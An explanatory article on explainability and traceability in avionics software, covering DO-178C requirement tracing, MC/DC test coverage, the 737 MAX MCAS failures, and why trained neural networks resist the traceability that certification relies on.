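# Explainability in avionics: from deterministic logic to neural networks and probabilistic models

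## What do deterministic, traceable and explainable mean in avionics?

Avionics are the electronic systems aboard an aircraft, including flight-control computers, autopilots, navigation units, displays and warning systems, and the software that runs on them. Explainability is the ability to give a person understandable, reliable, relevant and timely information about how such a system produces its results. For decades, engineers hardly needed the term for airborne software, because they wrote down what a program had to do, wrote code to do it, and could point to the lines behind any given behaviour.

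According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the conventional techniques regulators rely on assume that a designer can explain every aspect of a design, and that assumption does not extend readily to AI. It is hardest to apply to neural networks, which learn from examples. It is also hard to apply, for a different reason, to some decision systems that engineers compute from probabilistic models. Discussions of both tend to treat "deterministic", "traceable", "explainable" and "predictable" as interchangeable, although they mean different things.

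### Four separate properties

A system is *deterministic* if the same input and internal state always produce the same output. An autopilot may respond differently to two identical altitude readings because the pilot changed its mode in between, but it is still deterministic because the mode is part of its internal state. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, notes in a glossary that people sometimes use "deterministic" more loosely to mean conventional logic-based software, although a trained network can also be deterministic.

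A system is *traceable* if documents link each requirement, in both directions, to the design and code that implement it and to the tests that check it. Traceability is a property of the development record, so watching the system run will not reveal it. It is very important in DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, which the US standards body RTCA issued in 2011. The standard is meant to ensure safety, reliability and predictability. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), evaluators check traceability and "deterministic" use of resources such as processor time and memory as proxies for these qualities.

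The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives an official definition of *explainability* for AI in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, and most European discussion now starts from that definition. Explainability is the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with appropriate detail and timing, on how an AI application produces its results. A printout of a million numbers would not qualify, because a pilot could not understand it. Nor would a plausible story that does not match what the program computed, because it is not reliable. A perfect account that arrives after the landing is too late for the crew, though not for an investigator. EASA calls the information itself an "explanation".

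The agency expects the definition to change as research does. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published for comment a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends it to more techniques and to more autonomous systems. In a paper for a September conference of aviation directors, EASA (2026) gave a shorter description, based on the information people need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. This differs somewhat from the earlier definition, because a person can know a system's limitations very well without knowing how it arrives at a result.

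A system is *predictable* to people who know it if they can tell beforehand what it will do, accurately enough to act on the prediction.

A few cases show how these come apart:

- A trained network that finds the runway in the same image every time is deterministic, but its designers may not be able to explain how it does so.
- A training simulator that picks an engine failure at random, because a requirement tells it to, is traceable and explainable but not deterministic.
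- A ten-line altitude alert with no requirements document behind it is explainable but not traceable.
- An autopilot with dozens of interacting modes can be deterministic and traceable and still catch its crew by surprise.
- A camera system that always loses the runway in low sun is predictable to a pilot who has seen it happen, whether or not anyone can explain it.

None of the four is the same as safe. A program can have them all and faithfully carry out a bad requirement.

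### Neural networks and probabilistic models

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each unit in a layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the results and a constant together, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. For inputs x₁ and x₂, a unit computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where b is the constant and f is the function. The first layer might receive the brightness of every pixel in a camera image, and the last might give scores for "airplane", "bird" and "drone".

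A learning algorithm sets the network's weights. In supervised learning, the most common method in aviation proposals, people first assemble *training data*, such as images with correct labels. The network processes an image, a cost function measures how far its output is from the label, and the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the weights settle where the error is low. The finished network contains no explicit rule such as "airplanes have wings." Running it on new input is called *inference*, and it is ordinary arithmetic that a person could repeat by hand, given enough time. Every step is visible, but the network is hard to explain because an individual weight seldom stands for anything a person could give as a reason.

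A *probabilistic model* describes the world in terms of likelihoods. It might give an approaching aircraft a high probability of holding its course and small probabilities of climbing or turning. The uncertainty is in the model, and a computer can use the model without doing anything random.

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960 and which the Apollo programme soon used for navigation, makes the point well. It combines a prediction with a measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Suppose an airplane's inertial sensors, which track motion by measuring acceleration and rotation, put it 1,000 metres past a waypoint with a standard deviation of 30 metres. A satellite receiver puts it at 1,040 metres with a standard deviation of 10. The filter squares the deviations to get variances of 900 and 100, and from them computes a gain:

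K = 900 / (900 + 100) = 0.9

It then moves the estimate nine-tenths of the way towards the satellite fix, to 1,000 + 0.9 × 40 = 1,036 metres. The new variance is (1 − 0.9) × 900 = 90, which gives a standard deviation of about 9.5 metres, slightly better than either source alone. Real filters use matrices to do the same for position, velocity and sensor errors together, many times a second.

The filter uses probability throughout, but it is deterministic because the same readings from the same starting state give the same estimate. It is also fully explainable, because every number in it represents a known quantity. If the estimate jumps, an engineer can find out whether the cause was the measurement, the gain or the assumed noise. An explainable estimate can still be wrong. If reflections off terrain make the receiver much less accurate than its nominal 10 metres, the filter will rely on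 it too heavily, and the engineer will be able to show exactly why the position was wrong. Explainability depends less on whether a method uses probability than on whether the quantities inside it mean something to the people who must account for it.

### Frozen, sampled and still learning

"AI" on an aircraft could mean a model that never changes, a model whose output is partly random, or a model that keeps training in flight. The FAA's terminology mainly distinguishes systems by whether they change during operation. Its roadmap calls implementations that stay static in operation *learned AI*. Developers train them beforehand, and safety assurance takes place before the system enters service. *Learning AI* continues to adapt while in use. *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024), a presentation by the agency's chief scientist for AI, describes learned AI as creating deterministic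 algorithms.

A *frozen model*, whose parameters do not change in service, is the simplest case of learned AI. Its developers may use flight data to train a better version and install it, but each new version must go through assurance again. A frozen model is deterministic if the hardware carries out the arithmetic identically each time, a condition that has caused some dispute.

Some models have fixed weights but variable output. In a large language model, for example, the network computes a probability for each possible next word, and the program usually draws one at random. Under the FAA's test, such a model counts as learned because nothing in it changes between flights, yet the same question can produce different answers. To make the output repeatable, engineers can have the program always take the most probable option, or they can record the seed, the number from which the random-number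 generator starts, and count it as part of the internal state.

A model that keeps learning in service could be called deterministic if its current weights count as internal state, but it would still no longer be the model that engineers tested. The FAA accepts that nobody can qualify every version of such a system, so any assurance would have to cover the learning process itself, which the FAA regards as a research topic. The Air Current reports that the first certification efforts concern frozen models, whose weights don't change in service.

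### Failure conditions and assurance levels

How much evidence a system needs depends on what happens if it goes wrong. Safety assessment therefore begins with the system's functions and the *failure conditions* that could result if one is lost or malfunctions. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* points out that a malfunction is often worse than a loss, because the crew will turn to a backup if the altitude display goes blank, but a wrong altitude may look normal.

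The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the classes and their numerical targets for large airplanes. Each class corresponds to a *design assurance level* (DAL, or "development assurance level" in some documents), a grade from A to E that sets how rigorously engineers must develop the item.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | DAL |
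|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; much heavier crew workload | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly heavier workload | 10⁻³ or less, for reference only | D |
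| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

Passenger entertainment is the usual example of a Level E system. The pairing in the table is for transport airplanes and can be less strict for other aircraft. For example, the FAA suggests that Level D may be enough on a small uncrewed aircraft, even for a system that could lead to loss of control.

Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion from past accident rates. Serious accidents once happened about once in every million flight hours. For comparison, the International Federation of Airworthiness notes that a life of 100 years lasts roughly 876,000 hours. Aircraft systems caused around a tenth of those accidents, or one in every ten million hours. Regulators then assumed, more or less arbitrarily, that an airplane has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them, which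 gives each a limit of one in a billion hours.

A thousand airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulate 90 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, a given catastrophic condition has an expected count of 0.09 over the life of the fleet. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, a given hazardous condition would occur about nine times. The design must also ensure that no single failure is catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

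This scheme is hard to apply to software. The maker of a hydraulic pump can count how many wear out and compute a failure rate, but software does not wear out. A mistake in the code is there from the start and takes effect whenever the right conditions occur. The FAA separates *errors* (mistakes in requirements, design or implementation) from *failures*, though it recognises that errors can cause failures. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains that the industry has no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. The industry therefore relies on planned activities that find and remove mistakes, with more activities and more independent checking at the higher levels, so Level A does not mean that anyone has measured a software failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

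John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, has called this a conundrum. He says the system-level targets are probabilities, but software assurance aims to show correctness, and it is unclear how an amount of assurance converts into a probability. There is little evidence on this. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014), on the previous edition of the standard, found no public data on the defect rate that Level A achieves, and cited an analysis in which Levels A and B did not differ significantly. It also noted that, with more than 22,000 certified jets in service, investigators had ascribed no hull loss in passenger service to software failure. That was before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading much as its designers had specified. The process seems good at making code match its requirements, but it offers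 less protection when the requirements are wrong.

### Who needs an explanation

EASA names four groups: the people who develop an AI application, those who approve it, those who work with it in operation, and those who analyse afterwards what it did. It gives developers, certifiers and investigators a single list of needs because they all want a very detailed view of the system's internals. Some of these needs matter more to one group than to another. Developers (software engineers and data scientists) want to know which inputs cause which outputs, where the model's limits lie, and whether it has picked up bias from the data. Certification authorities need support for the approval decision and for later oversight. Maintenance staff and safety investigators need to work out what the system did on a particular flight, and why. Explanation for these three groups, before or after operation,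 is *development explainability*.

Pilots and air traffic controllers need *operational explainability*, meaning explanations while the system is in use. EASA wants these explanations to help them anticipate what the system will do, understand its actions and decisions, and build trust in it. Details of a model's inner workings that would interest a developer may mean nothing to them, and they may have only seconds to take in an explanation, while an investigator has months.

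The two regulators differ on trust, at least in the words they use. The FAA deliberately avoids speaking of trust in AI and wants people to treat AI as a tool, never as a colleague. It asks instead that pilots have a solid understanding of the automation's modes, operation and malfunctions.

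## How is conventional avionics logic traced?

Under DO-178C, engineers start with what the aircraft needs from a program and restate it in increasing detail until they can write it as code. At each step, they record which item from the previous step each new item came from. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the standard as an acceptable way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. A company that chooses the standard must follow it in all applicable respects.

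A thrust reverser makes a convenient example. It turns an engine's thrust forwards to slow the airplane after touchdown, and it must stay shut in the air. In 1991 a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed away from Bangkok, and all 223 people aboard died. Suppose that software may let the reverser deploy only if A AND (B OR C), where:

- A means that the landing gear is carrying weight;
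- B means that the wheels are turning faster than some threshold;
- C means that the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, reads close to zero.

A faulty weight switch alone cannot release the reverser in cruise, because B and C would both be false. Because the logic requires only one of B and C, the reverser still works if the wheels skid on a wet runway or the altimeter fails.

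### From requirement to object code

The *system requirement* comes from the people who design the aircraft's systems. It might read: "The thrust reverser shall deploy only when the airplane is on the ground." Software engineers turn this into a *high-level requirement* for the program: "The software shall permit deployment if and only if the landing gear carries weight and either wheel speed exceeds 60 knots or radio altitude is below 5 feet." (The numbers are only illustrative.) A *low-level requirement* then names the variables, their units and the value to set, so that a programmer can write the code without making any further design decisions. In the language Ada, the *source code* could be:

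```
Deploy_Permitted := Weight_On_Wheels
   and (Wheel_Speed > 60.0 or Radio_Altitude < 5.0);
```

A compiler translates this into *object code*, the instructions that the processor runs.

Engineers usually have to add behaviour that the requirements one level up do not specify. For example, the system requirement above does not cover an altimeter that flags its own data as invalid, so they might decide that the program should then treat C as false. DO-178C calls such an addition a *derived requirement*. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that engineers must now give a reason for each derived requirement and pass it to the team responsible for the system safety assessment. A programmer's sensible decision may create a hazard that only someone with a view of the whole aircraft would notice.

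The 2011 edition also made trace records a separate required product. Their links run in both directions, and each link supports a different conclusion.

| Link | What a reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|
| System requirement ↔ high-level requirement | The software requirements omit nothing that the system needs from the program, and any additions are declared |
| High-level ↔ low-level requirement | The detailed design covers every required behaviour, and any additions are declared |
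| Low-level requirement ↔ source code | Every requirement has code, and no code exists without a requirement |
| Source code ↔ object code | The compiler has added nothing that engineers have not examined |
| Requirement ↔ test case | Every requirement has tests |
| Test case ↔ test procedure | Engineers have turned every case into steps that they can run |
| Test procedure ↔ test result | They have run all of them |

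A reviewer can trace from the requirements to the code to find anything the developers left out, and trace back from any line of code to check why it is there. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey by researchers at Airbus and the University of Toulouse, argues that requirements and traceability together let engineers interpret every line of conventional software.

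A trace link is only a record, however, and someone could attach the wrong requirement to a line of code, or the right requirement to a line that does more than it should. Reviewers therefore have to read both the requirement and the code, and developers also check the code by running it.

### Four tests for three conditions

Engineers write both the tests and their expected results from the requirements. If they wrote tests from the code, they would tend to accept whatever the code does as correct, and they would miss any requirement that nobody had implemented. After running the tests, they measure how much of the code's structure was exercised, which is called *structural coverage*.

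The strictest form that DO-178C requires is *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). In the example, A, B and C are *conditions*, and the whole expression is a *decision*. The tests must make each condition both true and false, make the decision come out both ways, and show that each condition can change the outcome independently. Four tests are enough:

| Test | A: weight on wheels | B: wheel speed | C: radio altitude | Deployment permitted? |
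|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | True |
| FTF | False | True | False | False |
| TFF | True | False | False | False |
| TFT | True | False | True | True |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A must be responsible for the change. The same reasoning applies to B when comparing TTF with TFF, and to C when comparing TFT with TFF.

Three conditions have eight possible combinations, so MC/DC saves only a few tests here. MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for n independent conditions, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) reports a count of the logical expressions in five pieces of Level A equipment from two airplane models. About four in five expressions had a single condition, but two expressions had 36 or more. For 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at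 least 37 tests, while testing every combination would take about 69 billion, or almost 22 years at 100 tests a second.

Weaker measures can miss programming errors. *Statement coverage* requires only that every statement run at least once, so any single test achieves it for the reverser logic, which is one statement. *Decision coverage* requires the decision to come out both true and false, which TTF and FTF achieve. But if the programmer had forgotten B and C and written only A, the code would pass both tests. TFF would expose the mistake, because the code would return true when the required result is false.

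Even full MC/DC does not prove that the code is right. The four tests never make B and C true together, although both would normally be true just after touchdown. If the programmer had written "exclusive or" (true when exactly one input is true) instead of "or", the code would pass all four tests and then lock the reverser at the start of a normal landing roll. Hayhurst and colleagues note that MC/DC permits a set of tests that cannot distinguish the two operators.

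Misplaced brackets could also go undetected. The expression (A AND B) OR C gives the same results as the correct one on all four tests, and a coverage tool would report full MC/DC for it. The two expressions differ when A is false and C is true, so the faulty version could release the reverser a few feet above the runway. Engineers would catch the error if they replaced FTF with FFT, a test the faulty code fails. The new set still satisfies MC/DC because FFT and TFT differ only in A.

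The way a programmer writes the logic also affects which tests MC/DC requires. (A AND B) OR (A AND C) means the same as the original, but A appears twice, and the standard counts each appearance as a separate condition. The older definition of MC/DC required changing one condition while holding the others fixed, which is impossible when both conditions are A. As Pothon explains, DO-178C officially accepts a variant called *masking* MC/DC, in which engineers analyse the logic to show which condition caused a change in the result. For instance, when C is false, the second bracket is false whatever A is, so any change must have come through the first. To show the effect of the second A, they need a test with A false and C true, which the original four tests left out.

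The thresholds need tests of their own. One wheel speed above 60 knots and one below will satisfy MC/DC for B, but tests at 0 and 140 knots would also pass if the programmer had typed 6 or 100 instead of 60. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing exactly at the threshold and slightly above and below it. MC/DC does not require these tests or determine the choice between FTF and FFT, so much depends on whether the engineers wrote good tests from the requirements.

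### What untested code reveals

Suppose that a programmer adds an override, D, so that mechanics can open the reverser in the hangar, and leaves it in the delivered code:

```
Deploy_Permitted := (Weight_On_Wheels
   and (Wheel_Speed > 60.0 or Radio_Altitude < 5.0))
   or Maintenance_Override;
```

No requirement mentions the override, so no requirement-based test sets it to true. The tests still achieve full statement and decision coverage, but not full MC/DC, because they never show the effect of D. When engineers investigate that gap, they find this line, which contains an *unintended function* that nobody specified and that could open the reverser in flight.

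A gap in coverage can have several causes. NASA's software engineering handbook lists four, and they call for different remedies:

- **A missing requirement.** The mechanics may really need the override, but nobody wrote it down. Engineers add the requirement, and the safety team then has a chance to object to it.
- **A missing test.** The requirement exists, but nobody tested it fully.
- **Extraneous code.** No requirement calls for the code and the program does not need it, so engineers should normally remove it. *Dead code*, which can never run, is one kind of extraneous code.
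- **Deactivated code.** Developers included it on purpose, perhaps for a version of the airplane with different engines. DO-178C requires it to trace to requirements, and the design must include a way to prevent it from running by accident.

Engineers could raise coverage to 100% by writing a test that sets D to true and accepts any result, but they would lose the information the gap gave them. DO-178C therefore counts only requirement-based tests towards structural coverage.

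The rule also affects the requirements. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* points out that if tests come from the requirements and must exercise every branch of the code, the requirements need almost the same branching structure as the code. The more detailed version would prompt a tester to try a landing with skidding wheels, while "Deploy only on the ground" would not.

Test coverage cannot reveal a function missing from both the requirements and the code. For example, if nobody has considered what should happen when the altimeter fails, the code has no lines for that case, and the tests can reach full coverage despite the omission.

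### From Level A to Level D

Only Level A software needs all of the evidence described so far.

| Required evidence | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests cover high-level requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests cover low-level requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tests run every statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tests take every decision both ways | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tests show each condition's independent effect (MC/DC) | Yes | No | No | No |
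| Engineers verify object code that does not trace to source code | Yes | No | No | No |

Level E has no objectives. The previous edition, DO-178B, had 66 objectives for Level A, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D.

Level A requires additional verification of object code because a compiler may add instructions that correspond to nothing in the source, such as a check that a number lies within its permitted range. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every source statement in a logic-heavy program might cover 75% or less of the object code. Developers do not have to repeat MC/DC on the object code, but they must show that any code they cannot trace to the source is correct. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* examines the output of one of the company's own compilers for this purpose.

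The chain is much shorter at Level D. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists the objectives for this level, and none concerns developing low-level requirements or source code. A reviewer can trace a requirement to its tests and see that the program passes them, but the standard does not require evidence of how the program meets the requirement. Pothon explains that the 2011 edition dropped these objectives from Level D mainly to make it easier to use off-the-shelf software, whose vendors often do not supply the source code. The developer still needs the source code for other reasons, such as regenerating the program later. Vidot and colleagues' statement that engineers can interpret every line of conventional avionics code is therefore a fair account of what the standard ensures at Levels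 A to C, but not at Level D.

### When the requirement is wrong

Rushby (2007), in *Scientific Certification*, describes DO-178B as "about correctness, not safety". Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reached a similar view of DO-178C when they wrote out the argument that the standard leaves implicit. They found that this argument fundamentally depends on a separate safety process and on the system requirements.

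Reverser logic has worked as specified and still gone wrong because the specification did not suit the landing. In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in rain with a tailwind, banked slightly into an expected crosswind. Its logic required weight on both main landing gear legs before the reversers could deploy, and the left leg touched down about nine seconds after the right. The reversers and other braking aids activated too late, the airplane overran the runway, and two people died.

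The Boeing 737 MAX had a far more serious fault of this kind. Its larger engines, which sit farther forward, changed how the airplane handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. Its basic logic was hardly more complicated than the reverser's. If the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack was above a threshold, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but five seconds after they released the switches, it could start again if the angle-of-attack reading was still high. MCAS took that reading from only one of the airplane's two sensors.

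In October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. In March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's hazard assessment of MCAS. Boeing had classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which allows a probability 10,000 times higher than for a catastrophic condition. It had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, pull back on the control column, and promptly trim away the extra force. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer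 as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that triggered MCAS in the accidents. The test pilots did not face the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude alerts that this failure also set off.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that the assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were incorrect. Because of these assumptions, Boeing judged a single sensor acceptable, and the design met all certification requirements. The committee also found that the lack of guidance on MCAS in flight manuals and training made it harder for crews to respond. By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions for responding to an unintended activation.

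Neither investigation attributed the crashes to MCAS code that departed from its requirements. A complete trace would have led a reviewer from the code to an existing requirement for nose-down trim. The mistaken assumption was in the hazard assessment, and DO-178C doesn't require a trace link from a software function to the pilot's manual. Separately, pilots can lose track of what automation is doing even when their manuals describe it.

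The process can also fail to catch a mismatch between software and requirements, as happened with a related fault on the MAX. The airplane was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In 2017, after deliveries had begun, Boeing engineers discovered that the display software showed this alert only on airplanes with an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Lion Air had not bought the gauge. The Indonesian committee counted the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the crash, partly because the alert could have helped mechanics find the bad sensor after an earlier flight.

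Because MCAS was conventional logic, people could read it, work out what had gone wrong, and rewrite it. Investigators could match the stabilizer movements on the flight recorders to the conditions in the logic, and engineers could change those conditions one by one, which they could not do in a neural network trained for the same job. The version that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and will not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer further than the pilot can counter with the control column. Engineers could state each of these changes as a requirement and trace it to code and tests.

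Although the logic was readable, correcting it was slow. Boeing began work on new software soon after the Lion Air crash but had not released it when the Ethiopian airplane crashed more than four months later.

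## What is lost when a neural network replaces written logic?

With the thrust reverser, a reviewer could trace any line of code to the requirement it implemented. When training produces the implementation, the links between levels of requirements "are broken", according to the FAA's roadmap. Engineers cannot derive requirements that directly describe the network, so they have nothing to check against the higher-level requirements. At the lower level they have only the network itself, which may be thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic.

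Engineers write the program that does the network's multiplying and adding, and they can still trace it to a description of the trained network and test it by conventional methods. They can therefore show that the aircraft's computer runs exactly the network that came out of training, but tracing cannot establish whether training produced the right network.

Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, had reached much the same diagnosis through a joint committee that they set up in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), subtitled "Statement of Concerns", assesses whether existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems suit machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, boils the concerns down to three contrasts:

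- Conventional engineering starts from knowledge that people have written down as requirements and models, while machine learning starts from data.
- People design conventional software for other people to read and audit, but nobody can directly understand the design of a complex trained model.
- Conventional source code traces to functional requirements, but the low-level design that a machine develops does not trace directly to functional needs.

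### Where the requirements go

Engineers often choose a neural network because they cannot write out the function. For example, Vidot and colleagues note that no text or model can describe every way a runway might look in all weather and light, so developers collect millions of images and hope these will complete the requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) argue in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* that if engineers could divide such a task into pieces precise enough to code, they would code them. On this view, the low-level requirements are missing because of the task, and banning networks would remove the function without supplying the requirements.

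Some proposed networks, however, replace an existing method to save memory or computing time, as Cofer (2023) notes in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace. Engineers can compare such a network with the method it replaces.

Aravantinos and Diehl say that everything the training software needs to produce a network takes the place of low-level requirements. This consists of the training data, the architecture (the arrangement of the layers) and a "learning configuration", which includes the cost function, the training settings, the random seeds and the versions of the software and hardware.

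The training data contain part of the requirement because each labelled image specifies the output the network should give for that input. A wrong label therefore makes that part of the requirement wrong. If no image shows a runway under snow, the training data don't specify how the network should handle snow, even if the high-level requirement includes the words "in all weather".

Another part is in the cost function. A reverser that opens in flight can kill everyone aboard, while one that stays shut on the ground removes some of the braking. If the cost function counts both mistakes equally, training will favor a network that opens the reverser once in flight over one that fails to open it twice on the ground. An engineer could multiply the cost of an opening in flight by a thousand, expressing a safety requirement as a number. But training only reduces the total cost, and does not guarantee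 that the network will never make a particular mistake.

Some tracing is still possible. Aravantinos and Diehl consider a requirement to recognise obstacles "in urban context". Every image in the data set would trace to this requirement, so the link would not justify including any particular image. They therefore propose an intermediate document that divides the domain into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts, so that engineers can link each image to a part and see which parts have too few. They reject using software to link each weight to the images that influenced it most, because a reviewer could not interpret the result. They would rather record the engineers' decisions, linking each version of the network to the previous one and to a score that shows an improvement. They admit that a developer could cheat by submitting only the last version and claiming to have got it right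 first time.

In comments published with the paper, an anonymous reviewer objected that dividing the domain gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirement. The objection seems right, because these records can show why an image is in the data, or why engineers preferred the twelfth version to the eleventh, but not what the twelfth version will do.

### The reverser rule as one neuron

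The reverser rule, A AND (B OR C), is simple enough to fit in a single neuron. Let each input be 1 when true and 0 when false, and let the neuron compute

y = max(0, 2A + B + C − 2)

with deployment permitted when y is above 0.5. Another round of training might instead arrive at

z = max(0, 4A + 3B + 3C − 6)

with the same threshold. Both match the written rule on all eight possible inputs:

| A: weight on wheels | B: wheel speed | C: radio altitude | Written rule | y | z |
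|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 2 | 4 |

The most important requirement is that the reverser must stay shut unless the landing gear carries weight. One might expect to find it in the weight on A, but it isn't there. Write the neuron as max(0, aA + bB + cC + k), with a, b and c positive. It follows the rule on all eight inputs if:

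- b + c + k ≤ 0.5, so that the reverser stays shut without weight on the wheels;
- a + k ≤ 0.5, so that weight on the wheels is not enough alone;
- a + b + k > 0.5, so that wheel speed is enough to confirm a landing;
- a + c + k > 0.5, so that radio altitude is also enough.

The first condition does not involve *a*. The constant *k* appears in all four, so an engineer who adjusts it to satisfy one requirement may violate another. Infinitely many sets of numbers satisfy all four conditions, and no number corresponds to a single requirement.

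With three inputs, an engineer can write down the conditions and check them. Nobody can do this for a runway detector, because nobody can state "runway" as a condition on pixel values. A computer can calculate exactly how much a given output changes when one of the network's parameters changes, but engineers can't explain what that parameter is for. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) therefore goes too far, taken literally, when it calls it impossible to trace the effect of a single parameter on the output. Its reason is that a network may have millions of parameters and different inputs activate different subsets of them.

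Structural coverage is no more useful here. The neuron's code computes a sum, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and compares the result with 0.5. With all inputs true, the sum is 2 and the program permits deployment; with all inputs false, the sum is −2 and the program refuses. These two tests run every statement and take every branch. They also satisfy MC/DC, which required four tests for the written rule, because each decision in this code has only one condition.

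The same two tests also fully cover max(0, B + C − 1), and this neuron passes both. It ignores the landing gear, so it would open the reverser in the air if faults made B and C true together. Coverage tools don't detect the difference because they measure the code, and only the numbers in the neuron have changed.

Code for larger networks can be even easier to cover. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) describes generated code with no if-then-else patterns and no loops whose length depends on the data, so a single input would run all of it. Cofer concludes that structural coverage metrics do not work for networks, since 100% is too easy to reach and reveals neither unintended behaviour nor missing requirements. A gap in MC/DC exposed the mechanics' override in the written reverser logic because the override was a condition in the code, whereas an equivalent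 flaw in a network might appear only as slightly different weights.

Even the eight-case test does not establish how a neuron behaves when an input is between 0 and 1. Suppose A is a load sensor's reading of the fraction of the expected weight on the wheels. At A = 0.8, B = 1 and C = 0, y is 0.6 and z is 0.2, so the first neuron permits deployment and the second does not. With those values of B and C, the first permits deployment only when A is above 0.75, and the second only when A is above 0.875.

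When B and C are both true, the second neuron is less cautious than the first, although it looks more cautious. It opens the reverser at any load above 0.125, while the first needs a load above 0.25. In written logic, somebody would have had to choose the load at which the gear counts as carrying weight, and the safety team could have objected to the figure. Both neurons have such thresholds, but nobody chose them, and they change with the other inputs.

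Engineers could add a test at 0.8, and with only three inputs they could test very densely. They cannot do this with images, because even at 28 by 28 pixels and 256 levels of brightness, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible grey images. They also cannot assume that a network treats similar images alike. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) warns that the nonlinearity that makes networks flexible also allows sudden changes in output between nearly identical images.

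### Behaviour that nobody specified

Cofer describes a Boeing collision-avoidance network that shows how tests can miss unexpected behaviour. Engineers examined how the network steered an aircraft, using a program that mathematically checks properties of networks. When another aircraft was flying in the same direction at a dangerously short distance, under 2,750 metres, the network always turned away, as they expected. When the other aircraft was oncoming and already at the minimum distance, the network did not turn away. No requirement specified this behaviour, and there was no line of code for a reviewer to question.

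Vidot and colleagues list mislabelled or biased data and a poor learning process among the possible causes of such behaviour. They conclude that the usual development activities can neither measure nor prevent it. The FAA considers the largest challenge with AI to be assuring "innocuity", which roughly means that a system's unexpected behaviour does no unacceptable harm.

Unspecified behaviour also undermines *failure mode and effects analysis*, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences. A valve, for example, can stick open, stick closed or leak. Engineers can analyse the written reverser logic by taking each input in turn and checking what happens if it is wrong. The FAA doubts that this will work for a learned system, because the system's anomalous behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable".

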